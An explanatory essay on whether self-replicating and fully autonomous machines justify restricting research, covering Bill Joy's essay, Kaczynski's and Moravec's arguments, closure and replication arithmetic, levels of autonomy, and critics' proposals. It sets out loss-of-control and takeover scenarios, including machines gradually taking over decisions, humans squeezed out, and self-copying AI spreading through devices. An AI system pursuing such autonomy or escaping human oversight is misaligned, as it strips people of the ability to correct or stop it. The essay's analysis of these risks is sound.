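# Self-replicating robots and machines that make their own decisions: the risks and the case for restricting research

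## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

Self-replicating machines make working copies of themselves. Since 2000, public argument about them has treated two questions as one: whether anyone can predict what machines will do once they make all their own decisions, and whether the prospect of self-replicating machines justifies restricting research in robotics and related fields. An answer to either question does not settle the other. Someone who thinks such machines are unpredictable may still oppose a ban, while a person who confidently expects them to do harm may want one for that reason.

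The idea of self-reproducing machines is much older than the dispute. Taylor and Dorin, in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, trace it to the late 1600s, when critics of René Descartes's view that animals are machines argued that it absurdly implied machines could breed. Within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Samuel Butler and others were writing about machines that might evolve as well as breed, and around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of machine self-reproduction.

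### How the two questions came together

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, joined them. He had earlier written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (April 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, he writes that his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he talked with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, expected people to merge with robotic technology and come close to immortality. He gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

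In Kurzweil's book, Joy found a long quotation about a future in which machines do everything better than people. Its author wrote that if people let those machines make all their own decisions, "it is impossible to guess how such machines might behave." Kurzweil reveals only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to answer it.

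Kaczynski's passage is about people gradually handing over decisions to machines that make them better than people do, and it doesn't mention self-replicating machines. Joy added self-replication himself, with two other writers in mind. Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued that robots would eventually succeed human beings. Eric Drexler, the author of *Engines of Creation* and founder of the Foresight Institute, had popularised nanotechnology, the building of devices from individual molecules, and had warned that microscopic replicators might overrun living things (the "grey goo" problem). Drexler remained enthusiastic about nanotechnology, and *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, his 2001 article for *Scientific American*, predicts that the tiniest robots will transform manufacturing and society.

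Joy wrote that robots had one thing in common with engineered organisms and nanotechnology: "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." He grouped the three fields as GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge in order to limit the development of technologies judged too dangerous.

### What counts as self-replication

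A machine self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies. If the copies can't replicate, the original machine has to build every one itself, and growth never speeds up.

A bacterium is a self-replicator. It takes in simple nutrients, builds the parts of a second bacterium, copies its genetic instructions and divides, and both resulting cells can do the same.

A blacksmith can use a hammer, tongs, an anvil and a fire to forge another hammer and pair of tongs, and in time a second set of tools good enough to make a third. But the tools are not self-replicating, because the smith supplies the muscle, the skill and the plan. Drexler and his co-author Chris Phoenix call this kind of equipment an autoproductive system, meaning that people can use it to make a duplicate of itself, but only with substantial outside help.

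Using robot arms to build robot arms is ordinary industrial practice. *Introduction of Factories*, from the Japanese company FANUC, describes robots that cast motor parts, load machine tools, paint robot parts and assemble the amplifiers that drive the motors. On some other lines, workers still share the assembly of heavy parts with robots. The International Federation of Robotics, in *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*, put the output at around 8,000 robots a month, with thousands of robots at work in the factories. No arm there copies itself, because each performs only a step or two and the rest of the factory, its suppliers and its engineers do everything else. Most of the finished arms go to car plants to weld cars. The practical difference between this mass production and self-replication is that one month's robots do not raise FANUC's later output by making more robots.

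*Self-Reproducing Machines* argues that no system truly reproduces itself, because the copies are produced by a suitable structure in a suitable environment. This is true even of a bacterium. Taylor and Dorin therefore define a self-reproducing machine relative to a range of environments, and require it to collect and process its own raw materials. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a long technical survey of the field, require only that a manufacturing system be able to make an architecturally identical copy of itself. A robot that assembles a copy of itself from ready-made modules could meet Freitas and Merkle's definition but would not meet Taylor and Dorin's. Saying that a machine "can replicate" is therefore not very informative without also saying what it starts from.

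### Closure and replication time

Closure measures that starting point as the share of parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system supplies for itself. Freitas and Merkle explain it by imagining a factory broken down, building and machines included, into components, and asking whether the original factory could have made each one. If it could not, it cannot fully replicate. Full closure also requires the system to generate enough energy, in the right forms, and to have the information to direct all the work.

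A 1980 NASA study, which designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon, split the question of parts further into kind, number and speed. A factory might make every kind of bearing it contains but not enough of them, or make enough but too slowly to keep up with the rest of the construction. Adding a machine to make a missing part tends to create another gap, because the factory must then make that machine's parts too.

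A system with full closure still takes in matter and energy, but it gathers them from its surroundings without anyone's help. A system with partial closure stops copying itself when some outside supply stops. Freitas and Merkle cite studies of space manufacturing (of ordinary goods, not of replicators) that estimated 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. The parts that must still come from outside are called "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which humans must eat but most other vertebrates make for themselves. Microchips are usually the first example given, since producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

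Freitas and Merkle also cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit as a historical case of nearly full closure, since it took in ore, timber and coal and turned out cars. It is a weaker precedent for self-replication than it looks, because the closure applied to making cars and the complex never built a copy of itself, though it also made tractors and submarine chasers.

Replication time, the time one machine or factory needs to produce its own equivalent, is easily confused with production rate. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou that it presents as robots building robots, with one finished humanoid every ten minutes, according to Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*. Ten minutes is the planned interval between finished robots. As MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) pointed out, several robots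 can be in assembly at once, so build time can't be inferred from that interval; people still work in the plant, and UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do alone. The plant's replication time would be the time it needed to produce another such plant, which it cannot do.

For real and proposed replicators the figure varies enormously with size. Freitas and Merkle plotted 126 living species and nine actual or proposed artificial systems and drew a trend line through them:

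t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A replicator sixteen times heavier takes about twice as long. The formula gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kg and about ten years for a 100-ton factory. The designers of NASA's 100-ton lunar factory assumed one year. The line is at best a rough guide to machines because nearly all the points on the chart are organisms, but it may help explain why the smallest replicators worry people most.

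### Why copying changes the scale of a risk

Suppose a machine copies itself once per cycle, every copy does the same, and none wears out. After n cycles there are 2ⁿ machines: 1,024 after ten cycles, just over a million after twenty, and about 1.07 billion after thirty. A factory that built one ordinary machine per cycle would have made thirty by then. Thirty cycles take a little over a day at the 53-minute pace and thirty years at one year per cycle.

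Joy contrasted this with a bomb, which goes off once. The harm that one replicator can do is a poor guide to the harm that may follow from building it. Every faithful copy also inherits any fault in the first machine's instructions, so the billion machines would not fail independently of one another, whereas separately designed machines might. The growth looks harmless for most of its course because half of all the machines appear in the final cycle. If people become alarmed only when there are a million machines, a thousandth of the eventual total, twenty of the thirty cycles have already passed.

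Some of the assumptions behind this arithmetic matter more than others. Failures only slow growth. If half the machines manage a copy in each cycle, the population grows by a factor of 1.5 per cycle and reaches a billion after about 51 cycles instead of 30. But a shortage of parts can stop growth altogether. If every copy needs one microchip from outside and the store holds 1,000, copying ends at 1,001 machines, however short the replication time.

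*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a scheme called exponential assembly, in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms in the pattern 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The parts, power and control signals come from elsewhere, and the doubling stops when the surfaces are full, if not before. A system can therefore double rapidly even if its closure is low, meaning that it supplies little of what it needs, but people can stop the doubling by withholding supplies unless closure is very high.

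Imperfect copying makes self-replicating machines harder to forecast. *Self-Reproducing Machines* separates replicators meant for manufacturing, whose designers want every copy to be the same, from replicators meant to evolve, whose copies vary so that selection can act on them. A designer who knows the first machine in a line of exact copies knows something about all its descendants. That knowledge becomes less reliable as the copies vary, and researchers working on evolving replicators are specifically looking for abilities that nobody designed.

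### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and the simplest way to distinguish the degrees is by what a person still has to do. A robot that fells trees near power lines, for example, might pick a tree and wait for a person to approve the cut. It might announce the cut and go ahead after thirty seconds unless a person vetoes it. It might decide for itself what to cut while a person only watches on a screen. Or it might work with no person involved.

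Engineers have used scales like this for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) lists ten levels. At the lowest, the system offers no assistance. At intermediate levels, it acts if a human approves, or allows a human limited time to veto the action. At the highest, it acts without human intervention. Military writers use a coarser set of terms, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains. A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the process, a human "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automated process, and a human "out of the loop" is absent from it.

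A machine's place on such a scale depends on how its developer designs it as well as on how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes how a developer could build one software agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and research task at each. From the lowest level to the highest, the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent helps on request. At the highest, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can read its activity logs and stop it with an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change its course.

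A fully autonomous machine, in the sense that matters for Joy's question, makes all its own decisions, with no person approving them or able to reverse them. Other definitions are looser. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Whether fully autonomous AI agents already exist also depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that none are in operation yet, but under the test that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent that finishes its benchmark tasks without help would already rank at the highest level of autonomy.

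Human oversight means a person's practical ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what a machine does. An off switch provides no oversight if nobody dares to use it, which was Kaczynski's point about dependence. A bored observer also provides little oversight. The FAA standard advises against pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a stretch because attention lapses.

### Either property without the other

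A machine can replicate without being autonomous, or be autonomous without replicating. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further input from an operator, and such a weapon cannot make even its own spare parts. The factories of the United States together produce every kind of machine they contain, but people run them. Freitas and Merkle count such an economy as self-replicating whether people or machines control it. A lunar factory could likewise build a second factory out of moon dust while staff on Earth steered every step.

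A machine with only one of these properties leaves people some control. If dangerous machines can't replicate, there are only as many as people build. A replicator that can't make its own decisions stops when its operators withhold the next instruction, but this control weakens as the copies multiply. Suppose each machine needs one decision an hour and a person takes a minute to give it. One supervisor can then manage sixty machines, but six doublings turn one machine into sixty-four. After thirty doublings, about 18 million supervisors would have to be on duty at once.

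## The case for giving up the research

Joy's case for restricting research begins with this kind of doubling. He never set it out as a list, and his essay wanders through his childhood, the making of the atomic bomb and several long quotations. The reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so one accident or attack can grow far beyond the act that started it.
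2. Making them takes knowledge but no rare materials or large plants, so small groups and even individuals will be able to do it.
3. Companies develop them for profit, so no government sets the pace.
4. Defensive shields would come too late, or would be at least as dangerous as the things they were supposed to stop.
5. Relinquishment is therefore the only realistic course left.

In an interview with Casey Walker, Joy compared a released replicator to a flu that spreads until it reaches some limit, and said the harm could result from good intentions as well as bad ones. He made an exception for software because he thought copying on a computer network was a nuisance that could, at worst, take down a machine or a network. That exception is harder to defend now. Wright (2026), in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'*, reports a warning from the AI company Anthropic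 that self-copying AI able to spread through household devices could be months away.

The claim about knowledge came first. In October 1999, six months before the essay, Joy told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in *Technology and humanity reach crossroads* that twentieth-century weapons had the great advantage that they often required large-scale work or specialised facilities that few people had. The new technologies, he said, would be small and portable. In the essay he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

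An invented example shows why this matters so much to him. Suppose each group able to build a dangerous replicator has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one release that year is about 0.1 per cent if there are ten such groups, all of them governments, but about 63 per cent if there are 10,000, even though no group is more reckless. One release may be enough to cause a disaster because the replicator copies itself.

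Joy contrasted government weapons laboratories with companies competing for enormous profits. He thought momentum could keep a project going after its original purpose was gone, even without profits. The physicists at Los Alamos, for example, had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, but they kept working on their own bomb after Germany surrendered.

Joy's rejection of shields is the least developed part of his argument. Drexler had proposed a kind of nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He then wrote that shields against robots and engineered organisms face similar difficulties, but he didn't work through an example of either.

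Joy also considered leaving Earth, but wrote that this would abandon most people and that the danger would probably follow those who left. The proposed method also relied on self-replicating space probes, so it would not avoid self-replicating machines. Having rejected both escape and shields, he concluded that relinquishment was the only option left. That conclusion holds only if he considered every alternative, and he omitted at least two: designing replicators so that they cannot replicate out of control, and restricting particular designs instead of whole areas of knowledge.

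### Kaczynski's fork and the claim about dependence

The passage that first alarmed Joy contains a different argument. Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so no human work is necessary. Then either people let the machines make all their own decisions, or people keep control.

In the first case, he writes, nobody can guess the results, and humanity is at the machines' mercy. In the second, ordinary people may control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. A kindly one might keep people healthy and busy and treat those who were dissatisfied, but this would reduce them to "the status of domestic animals".

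Kaczynski's two alternatives leave out many possibilities. Machines could make some decisions and not others, as the scales of autonomy described earlier allow. He also claims that human control must belong to a tiny elite, but his only support is that it already does. A society in which voters or courts kept real power over the large systems would fit neither alternative. His better point is that replacing human labour would weaken everyone whose influence now depends on others needing their work. That could happen even if the machines obeyed perfectly.

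Kaczynski's claim about dependence is separate from the fork, and explains how people might arrive at the first branch without choosing it. He denies that people would deliberately hand over power or that machines would seize it. Instead, he argues that as society grows more complicated and machines grow more intelligent, people will let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running will become too complex for any person to make well, and by then switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Every step is reasonable for the person taking it, which makes the claim hard to dismiss. It doesn't require malice or self-replication, and because it is about what people do, evidence on how they use automated decisions can count for or against it.

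Joy condemned the bombings but held that calling the bomber a Luddite did not refute the argument. He thought it needed an answer for three reasons. First, it described unintended consequences, which engineers know well. Overuse of antibiotics had bred resistant bacteria, and spraying with DDT had bred resistant mosquitoes, because changes to a complex system spread in ways that are hard to predict. Second, after more than twenty years of trying to make software reliable, he believed that people overestimate their ability to design things. Third, Moravec had predicted something similar.

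The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, published at the time, complained that sensationalists had pounced on the long quotation from a murderer in Joy's essay, although the essay's thesis was about something else. Joy later wished that people reading the essay online could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting.

### Moravec's argument from competition

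Moravec argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would bid up their prices. People, unable to earn as much as the robots, could no longer afford food or somewhere to live, and would be "squeezed out of existence". This could happen without any robot intending it, as long as robots were more productive than people and everything went to the highest bidder.

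Moravec used the mammals of South America to show what happens when species meet superior competitors. Ten million years ago the continent was an island, with marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers. He wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, because the northern mammals had slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems.

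Research on the extinct predators gives this story little support. South America's main meat-eating mammals were the sparassodonts, relatives of the marsupials, and biologists had proposed that competition from northern carnivores killed them off. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* found no evidence of such competition in the case of the saber-tooth. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* attributes the decline of the whole group to several causes. Placental carnivores arrived sometime between nine and three million years ago, and the sparassodonts lasted until about three million years ago, so the two may have overlapped for far longer than the few thousand years in Moravec's account. The replacement was also incomplete, since only about half of South America's present mammals are of northern origin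 and opossums still live there.

The economic argument can hold even if the analogy fails. If robots can do all paid work for less than a person needs to live on, wages will not keep people alive. People who own land, power stations or robots would grow richer as prices rise, while people with only their labour to sell would be in the position Moravec describes. He conceded that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robot industries and support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while". His forecast therefore depends on whether people could keep making and enforcing laws over industries much more capable than they are.

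Joy cites both Kaczynski and Moravec, but their claims are in tension. Kaczynski says we can't conjecture about the results of letting machines make their own decisions, while Moravec predicts that they will price people out. Both can be right only if competition would produce that result whatever the machines decided. Some outcomes may be predictable in this way, just as a person who can't predict a single trade may still predict that a scarce good will become expensive.

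Unlike Joy, Moravec did not mind the prospect of intelligent machines surpassing people. The Futurist (1999) reports that he found this natural and quotes him calling the machines "children of our minds". Joy accepted much of Moravec's forecast but doubted that the robots would be humanity's children in any sense.

### What Joy would have required

Joy's model was the unilateral American decision to stop developing biological weapons, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention later extended to other countries. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, because the new technologies were mostly commercial. Inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to disclose their work, so he suggested new forms of intellectual property protection to make that bearable. He expected strong resistance to the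 loss of privacy and freedom of action.

Because inspection alone would not be enough, Joy also proposed that scientists and engineers adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered badly for doing so. He was following Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and who, fifty years after Hiroshima, called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.

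Joy never specifies in his essay which research would stop. This is a serious omission by his own standard, because he wrote that verification becomes harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Inspectors could measure radioactivity to check for nuclear weapons, but it is hard to know what they would look for in robotics. The same experiment to improve a robot's grip might help a warehouse or bring a self-replicating machine one step closer. Joy called verification difficult but not unsolvable, while The Register said his scheme did not seem very practical.

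### How the dated forecasts have fared

Joy wrote that the breakthrough enabling molecular assemblers, machines that build products molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not come by 2020. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, a critical look back, Pethokoukis says that such nanomachines are still a science-fiction cliché and that nanotechnology has largely produced better materials, such as coatings and waterproof fabrics. He also suggests that the fears Joy voiced may have helped steer the American government's nanotechnology programme away from Drexler's ideas. If so, the forecast failed partly because people heeded the warning. However, Joy also reported that physicists had once persuaded him the technology might not work at all.

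Joy's forecast about robots extends to 2030. He expected computers by then to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which assumes about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months for thirty years. He inferred that an intelligent robot might then be possible. His forecast was bolder than that of the roboticist he quoted, Moravec (1999), who predicted in *Robot* that machines would reach human level in 2040 and surpass people in 2050.

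Joy's date for intelligent robots looks much more plausible now, at least as far as intelligence is concerned, than it did at the time. The Register doubted that a robotic world was possible within its readers' lifetimes, and wondered whether some law of nature stopped a machine from being more intelligent than its inventor. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

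The other half is more doubtful. Joy wrote that once an intelligent robot exists, it is "only a small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. But a robot needs parts as well as instructions to copy itself, and even a very intelligent one can't make chips without a chip plant. The step would be possible if robots could do every job in an industrial economy, but that would take a system of mines, smelters and factories that nobody could build at home.

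### What the conclusion rests on

Much of Joy's essay could be wrong without changing its conclusion. Kaczynski's argument about machines making decisions and Moravec's argument about market competition could both be wrong, because an engineered plague or a runaway nanomachine would be dangerous without making decisions or competing in a market. Joy's dates could be off by decades, which would weaken his claim that the last chance to take control was near, but not his claim that the danger would come. He could also be wrong that companies would lead the work. If armies led it instead, the result might be a secret arms race, which he feared more than anything else.

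The case for giving up the research depends on the machines being able to replicate themselves, because ordinary regulation might work if they can't. It also depends on knowledge being enough to build them. If dangerous replicators require large plants, governments can monitor the plants without restricting the knowledge. Finally, the case requires that defences would fail, because otherwise there is no reason to give up the research.

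The case for giving up the research also depends on relinquishment working, which Joy discussed but did not establish. His own premise, that small groups with the right knowledge can do the work without rare materials or large facilities, makes this harder to believe. Inspectors would have very little to find, and one group that carried on in secret could undo the restraint of all the others. Joy partly acknowledged this when he wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied and can't go back in the box. His proposal therefore makes most sense for knowledge that nobody has yet, because it comes too late for anything already published.

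The premise about knowledge is weakest for robots. A small laboratory might be able to make a pathogen from its genetic sequence, but building a robot from its design also takes motors, bearings, batteries and chips. In August 2015 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us—Revisited*, quoted an open letter's point that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials. This supports only half of Joy's premise, because according to the letter the weapons would be mass-produced by "all significant military powers", which have factories. So the argument in its original form supports restricting some biology better than restricting robotics. The case against robotics has to rely on claims by Kaczynski and Moravec that the rest of the argument doesn't need.

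### Joy's later statements

Within months of publishing his essay, Joy was complaining that people had misread him. According to Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research*, he told a conference in 2000 that he was calling for a return to common sense, not a ban on some types of research. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, which proposes limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge and sending inspectors to check compliance.

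Part of the answer may be that he did not want governments to impose the limits. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he stood by everything he had written but said that scientific communities should police themselves, with an oath and with international organisations taking the lead. He had also drafted a book of remedies but held it back because they did not satisfy him. In 2004, he proposed making businesses that do risky research insure against catastrophe and letting guilds of scientists restrict access to dangerous ideas (The New York Times, *Proceed With Caution*, 2004). He thought the chance of a "civilization-changing event" might be as high as 50 per cent.

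By 2005 Joy's examples were mostly germs. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005), who had disagreed sharply in 2000, attacked the American government for publishing the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they called the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Joy had dismissed shields five years earlier, so either he had changed his mind or he thought vaccines and antivirals were more promising than the defences he had rejected.

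Joy still saw limits to technological solutions. In a 2006 talk, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower risk*, he said that more technology can't solve a problem of managing technology. The same year, he told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that access to some information had to be limited, and that he did not believe humanity would become extinct this century. His earlier essay had cited an estimate that the risk of extinction was at least 30 per cent.

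### Who argues this way now

Elon Musk comes closest to making this case about robots themselves. *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, a newspaper column by Fong, reports his estimate that autonomous systems and robots have a 10 to 20 per cent chance of annihilating humanity. But Musk is building humanoid robots at Tesla and describes the gamble as necessary for a future without labour. His example supports Joy's premise about commerce more than it supports relinquishment.

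Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, told the news agency AFP in 2026 that AI may in the long run not need people to act in the physical world, and that in the extreme case this could destroy humanity. He asked for safeguards like those on nuclear weapons in the interview, which the Cypriot newspaper Politis carried. Joy had thought nuclear controls were poorly suited to technologies that need no rare materials.

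The people who now want to stop research outright are mostly not targeting robots. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* that scientists, politicians and celebrities called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, would keep the ban until there was broad scientific agreement that development could be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Members of the US Congress, including Yassamin Ansari and Bernie Sanders, renewed the demand for curbs in November 2026, after Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that people might lose control of such systems. Wang added that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, which is close to Kaczynski's fear of dependence. Neither Wang's warning nor the 2025 statement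 depends on machines building copies of themselves, and a laboratory working on self-assembling robots could comply with the proposed ban without changing its work.

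## The cases against a broad ban

Joy met his critics within weeks, at a Stanford University forum in the spring of 2000. The audience of about 1,000 liked his call for limits on research, but his fellow scientists remained unconvinced, according to Salon's *Killjoy* (2000). Joy told the magazine that there was not much dispute about his analysis. That was true of Kurzweil, who agreed that the danger was real but thought Joy had the wrong remedy. Other critics thought Joy had exaggerated the danger because he misunderstood how technologies develop. All of them opposed a ban on whole fields of research.

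### Kurzweil's alternative

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, rejected giving up broad fields such as nanotechnology, but wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought self-replicating technologies were not feasible. He expected that routine biotechnology laboratories would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought self-replicating nanomachines were at least one decade away, and probably more than two.

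Kurzweil's first reason was that the benefits and the dangers come from the same work. He again quoted Kaczynski, who argued that medicine can't advance without chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kaczynski concluded that people should give up all modern technology. Kurzweil agreed that the good and bad parts were entangled but thought the good far outweighed the bad. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were abandoning bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same techniques.

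The question is a little unfair to Joy, who wrote that his main concern about genetic engineering was the narrow one that someone could use it to create a plague. He even thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. But he never said which research should stop, so his critics could assume he meant all of it.

Kurzweil's second reason was that nobody is in charge of nanotechnology. A government can cancel a single weapons project, but he saw nanotechnology as the result of a long trend towards making everything smaller, which many separate projects were pursuing for their own purposes. Each project stood to make money, and he thought a country that dropped out would be committing "economic suicide".

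Finally, he argued that a ban would push the work underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it. Terrorists and other irresponsible people would then have a monopoly on the expertise.

Kurzweil proposed giving up only specific dangerous designs and leaving the rest of the field open, an approach he called fine-grained relinquishment. One of his examples was a proposal from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not develop physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicating devices that carry their own instructions. Each device would instead have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, a design called the broadcast architecture.

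Neither rule was written with robots in mind, but applied to them, the Foresight rule would in effect forbid very high closure outside a controlled setting. A company could still use robots to build robot arms from delivered parts. A laboratory could study modules that assemble themselves into copies of a robot, as long as people supplied the modules. But nobody could build a machine that gathered its own materials outdoors and made copies of itself.

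Kurzweil did not think such rules would be enough. He also wanted regulators, defences against each technology and computer-assisted police surveillance. He was encouraged by how well antivirus software had contained computer viruses, and he mentioned that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out words in telephone calls. People who dislike Joy's inspectors would find this plan about as intrusive.

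### Whether a ban would disarm the defenders

The philosopher Max More made the underground argument the centre of his case. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He pointed out that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though those weapons are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He saw no chance that six billion people would agree to give up technologies that promised them medical and military advantages. If only responsible parties gave them up, they would be disarming unilaterally. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster, so that they would have defences in time.

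Freitas and Merkle likewise argue that attempts to block nanotechnology research will fail and will slow responsible groups more than irresponsible ones. A ban would also stop work on countermeasures against runaway replicators, which Freitas had concluded could be effective but would take a lot of effort to develop and deploy.

The claim that a ban makes the world more dangerous depends on defences being good without one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that without a ban there is a 10 per cent chance that someone releases a dangerous replicator, and a 30 per cent chance that defences then fail. The chance of disaster is 3 per cent. Now suppose that a ban halves the chance of a release but leads people to neglect defences, which then fail 90 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster rises to 4.5 per cent, and the ban would have to cut the chance of a release by two thirds to keep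 the chance of disaster at 3 per cent. But if defences would have failed 90 per cent of the time anyway, the same ban lowers the chance of disaster from 9 per cent to 4.5.

Joy thought defenses would be a bad solution. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that attackers have an advantage because "defense has to be perfect". A defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones, while an attacker needs only one to get through. Freitas and Merkle also quote his complaint that a shield against runaway nanomachines looked so "outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

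Joy's best answer to people who would rely on defences is that defences have to be perfect. The same objection applies to his own remedy, a ban, because once a single laboratory has released a replicator, only a defence can help. Joy seems to have moved partly towards this view. In 2003 he told Reiss that since the technologies would not stop on their own, "the good guys" needed a head start. Freitas and Merkle took this as an admission that they were right, although a head start could also come from slowing everyone else down.

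More also objected on moral grounds. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice (believing in God) is worth making to avoid an infinite loss. He agreed that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction. He thought neither condition held, because billions of people suffer from diseases that the technologies might cure, and a worldwide ban had practically no chance of succeeding. He also raised an objection that no evidence about robots could settle. He valued knowledge and progress above mere survival, so he thought relinquishment might be wrong even if it did improve humanity's chances.

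### Why a narrow ban might hold when a broad one would not

Kurzweil's claims are in tension. If a ban on nanotechnology would drive the work underground, a narrower ban on self-replicating nanomachines might do the same, and terrorists who would ignore the broad ban would presumably ignore the narrower one too. Max More conceded in his essay for the Extropy Institute that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse even fine-grained limits.

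The best way to resolve the difficulty is to compare what people would lose under each ban. Freitas and Merkle argue that manufacturers can get the benefits of nanotechnology from factories that can't move about, live off natural materials or mutate. They quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, which judged that a device able to consume the natural world would have essentially no military or commercial value. Hardly anyone wants free-living replicators, so banning them would take away little, whereas a ban on nanotechnology would deprive whole industries of something valuable.

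A narrow ban can also work despite some cheating. Responsible researchers, who would leave the field under a broad ban, stay in it and keep the skills to notice a forbidden device and work out how to stop it.

Freitas and Merkle wanted to put the narrow ban into law. In 2000 Freitas had called for an immediate international moratorium on building "autonomous foraging replicators" out of non-biological hardware. It would cover robots as well as nanomachines but allow software simulations. Phoenix and Drexler later agreed that the law should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Freitas and Merkle compared this to how society treats explosives. Anyone can buy a highway flare, most American states let only licensed professionals set off large fireworks, and treaties restrict nuclear explosives to a handful of nations.

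The argument from incentives has two gaps. It doesn't cover people who want to do harm or show off. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology itself warned that some hobbyists would find the challenge irresistible, as computer virus writers evidently do. The argument is also weaker for robots than for nanomachines. A factory that could copy itself on the Moon, or a mine that could build more mines, would be worth a great deal, and the version that needed the fewest outside supplies would probably be worth the most. Companies would therefore have good reason to work towards the designs that a narrow ban would forbid.

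Fine-grained relinquishment is also hard to enforce, because the forbidden work closely resembles the permitted work. Joy's warning about verification is therefore a better reply to it than he seems to have noticed. An inspector can find out fairly easily whether a laboratory builds robots. But to enforce a ban only on robots that carry the full instructions for copying themselves, the inspector would have to examine the software of every machine, and an update could turn a permitted robot into a forbidden one overnight.

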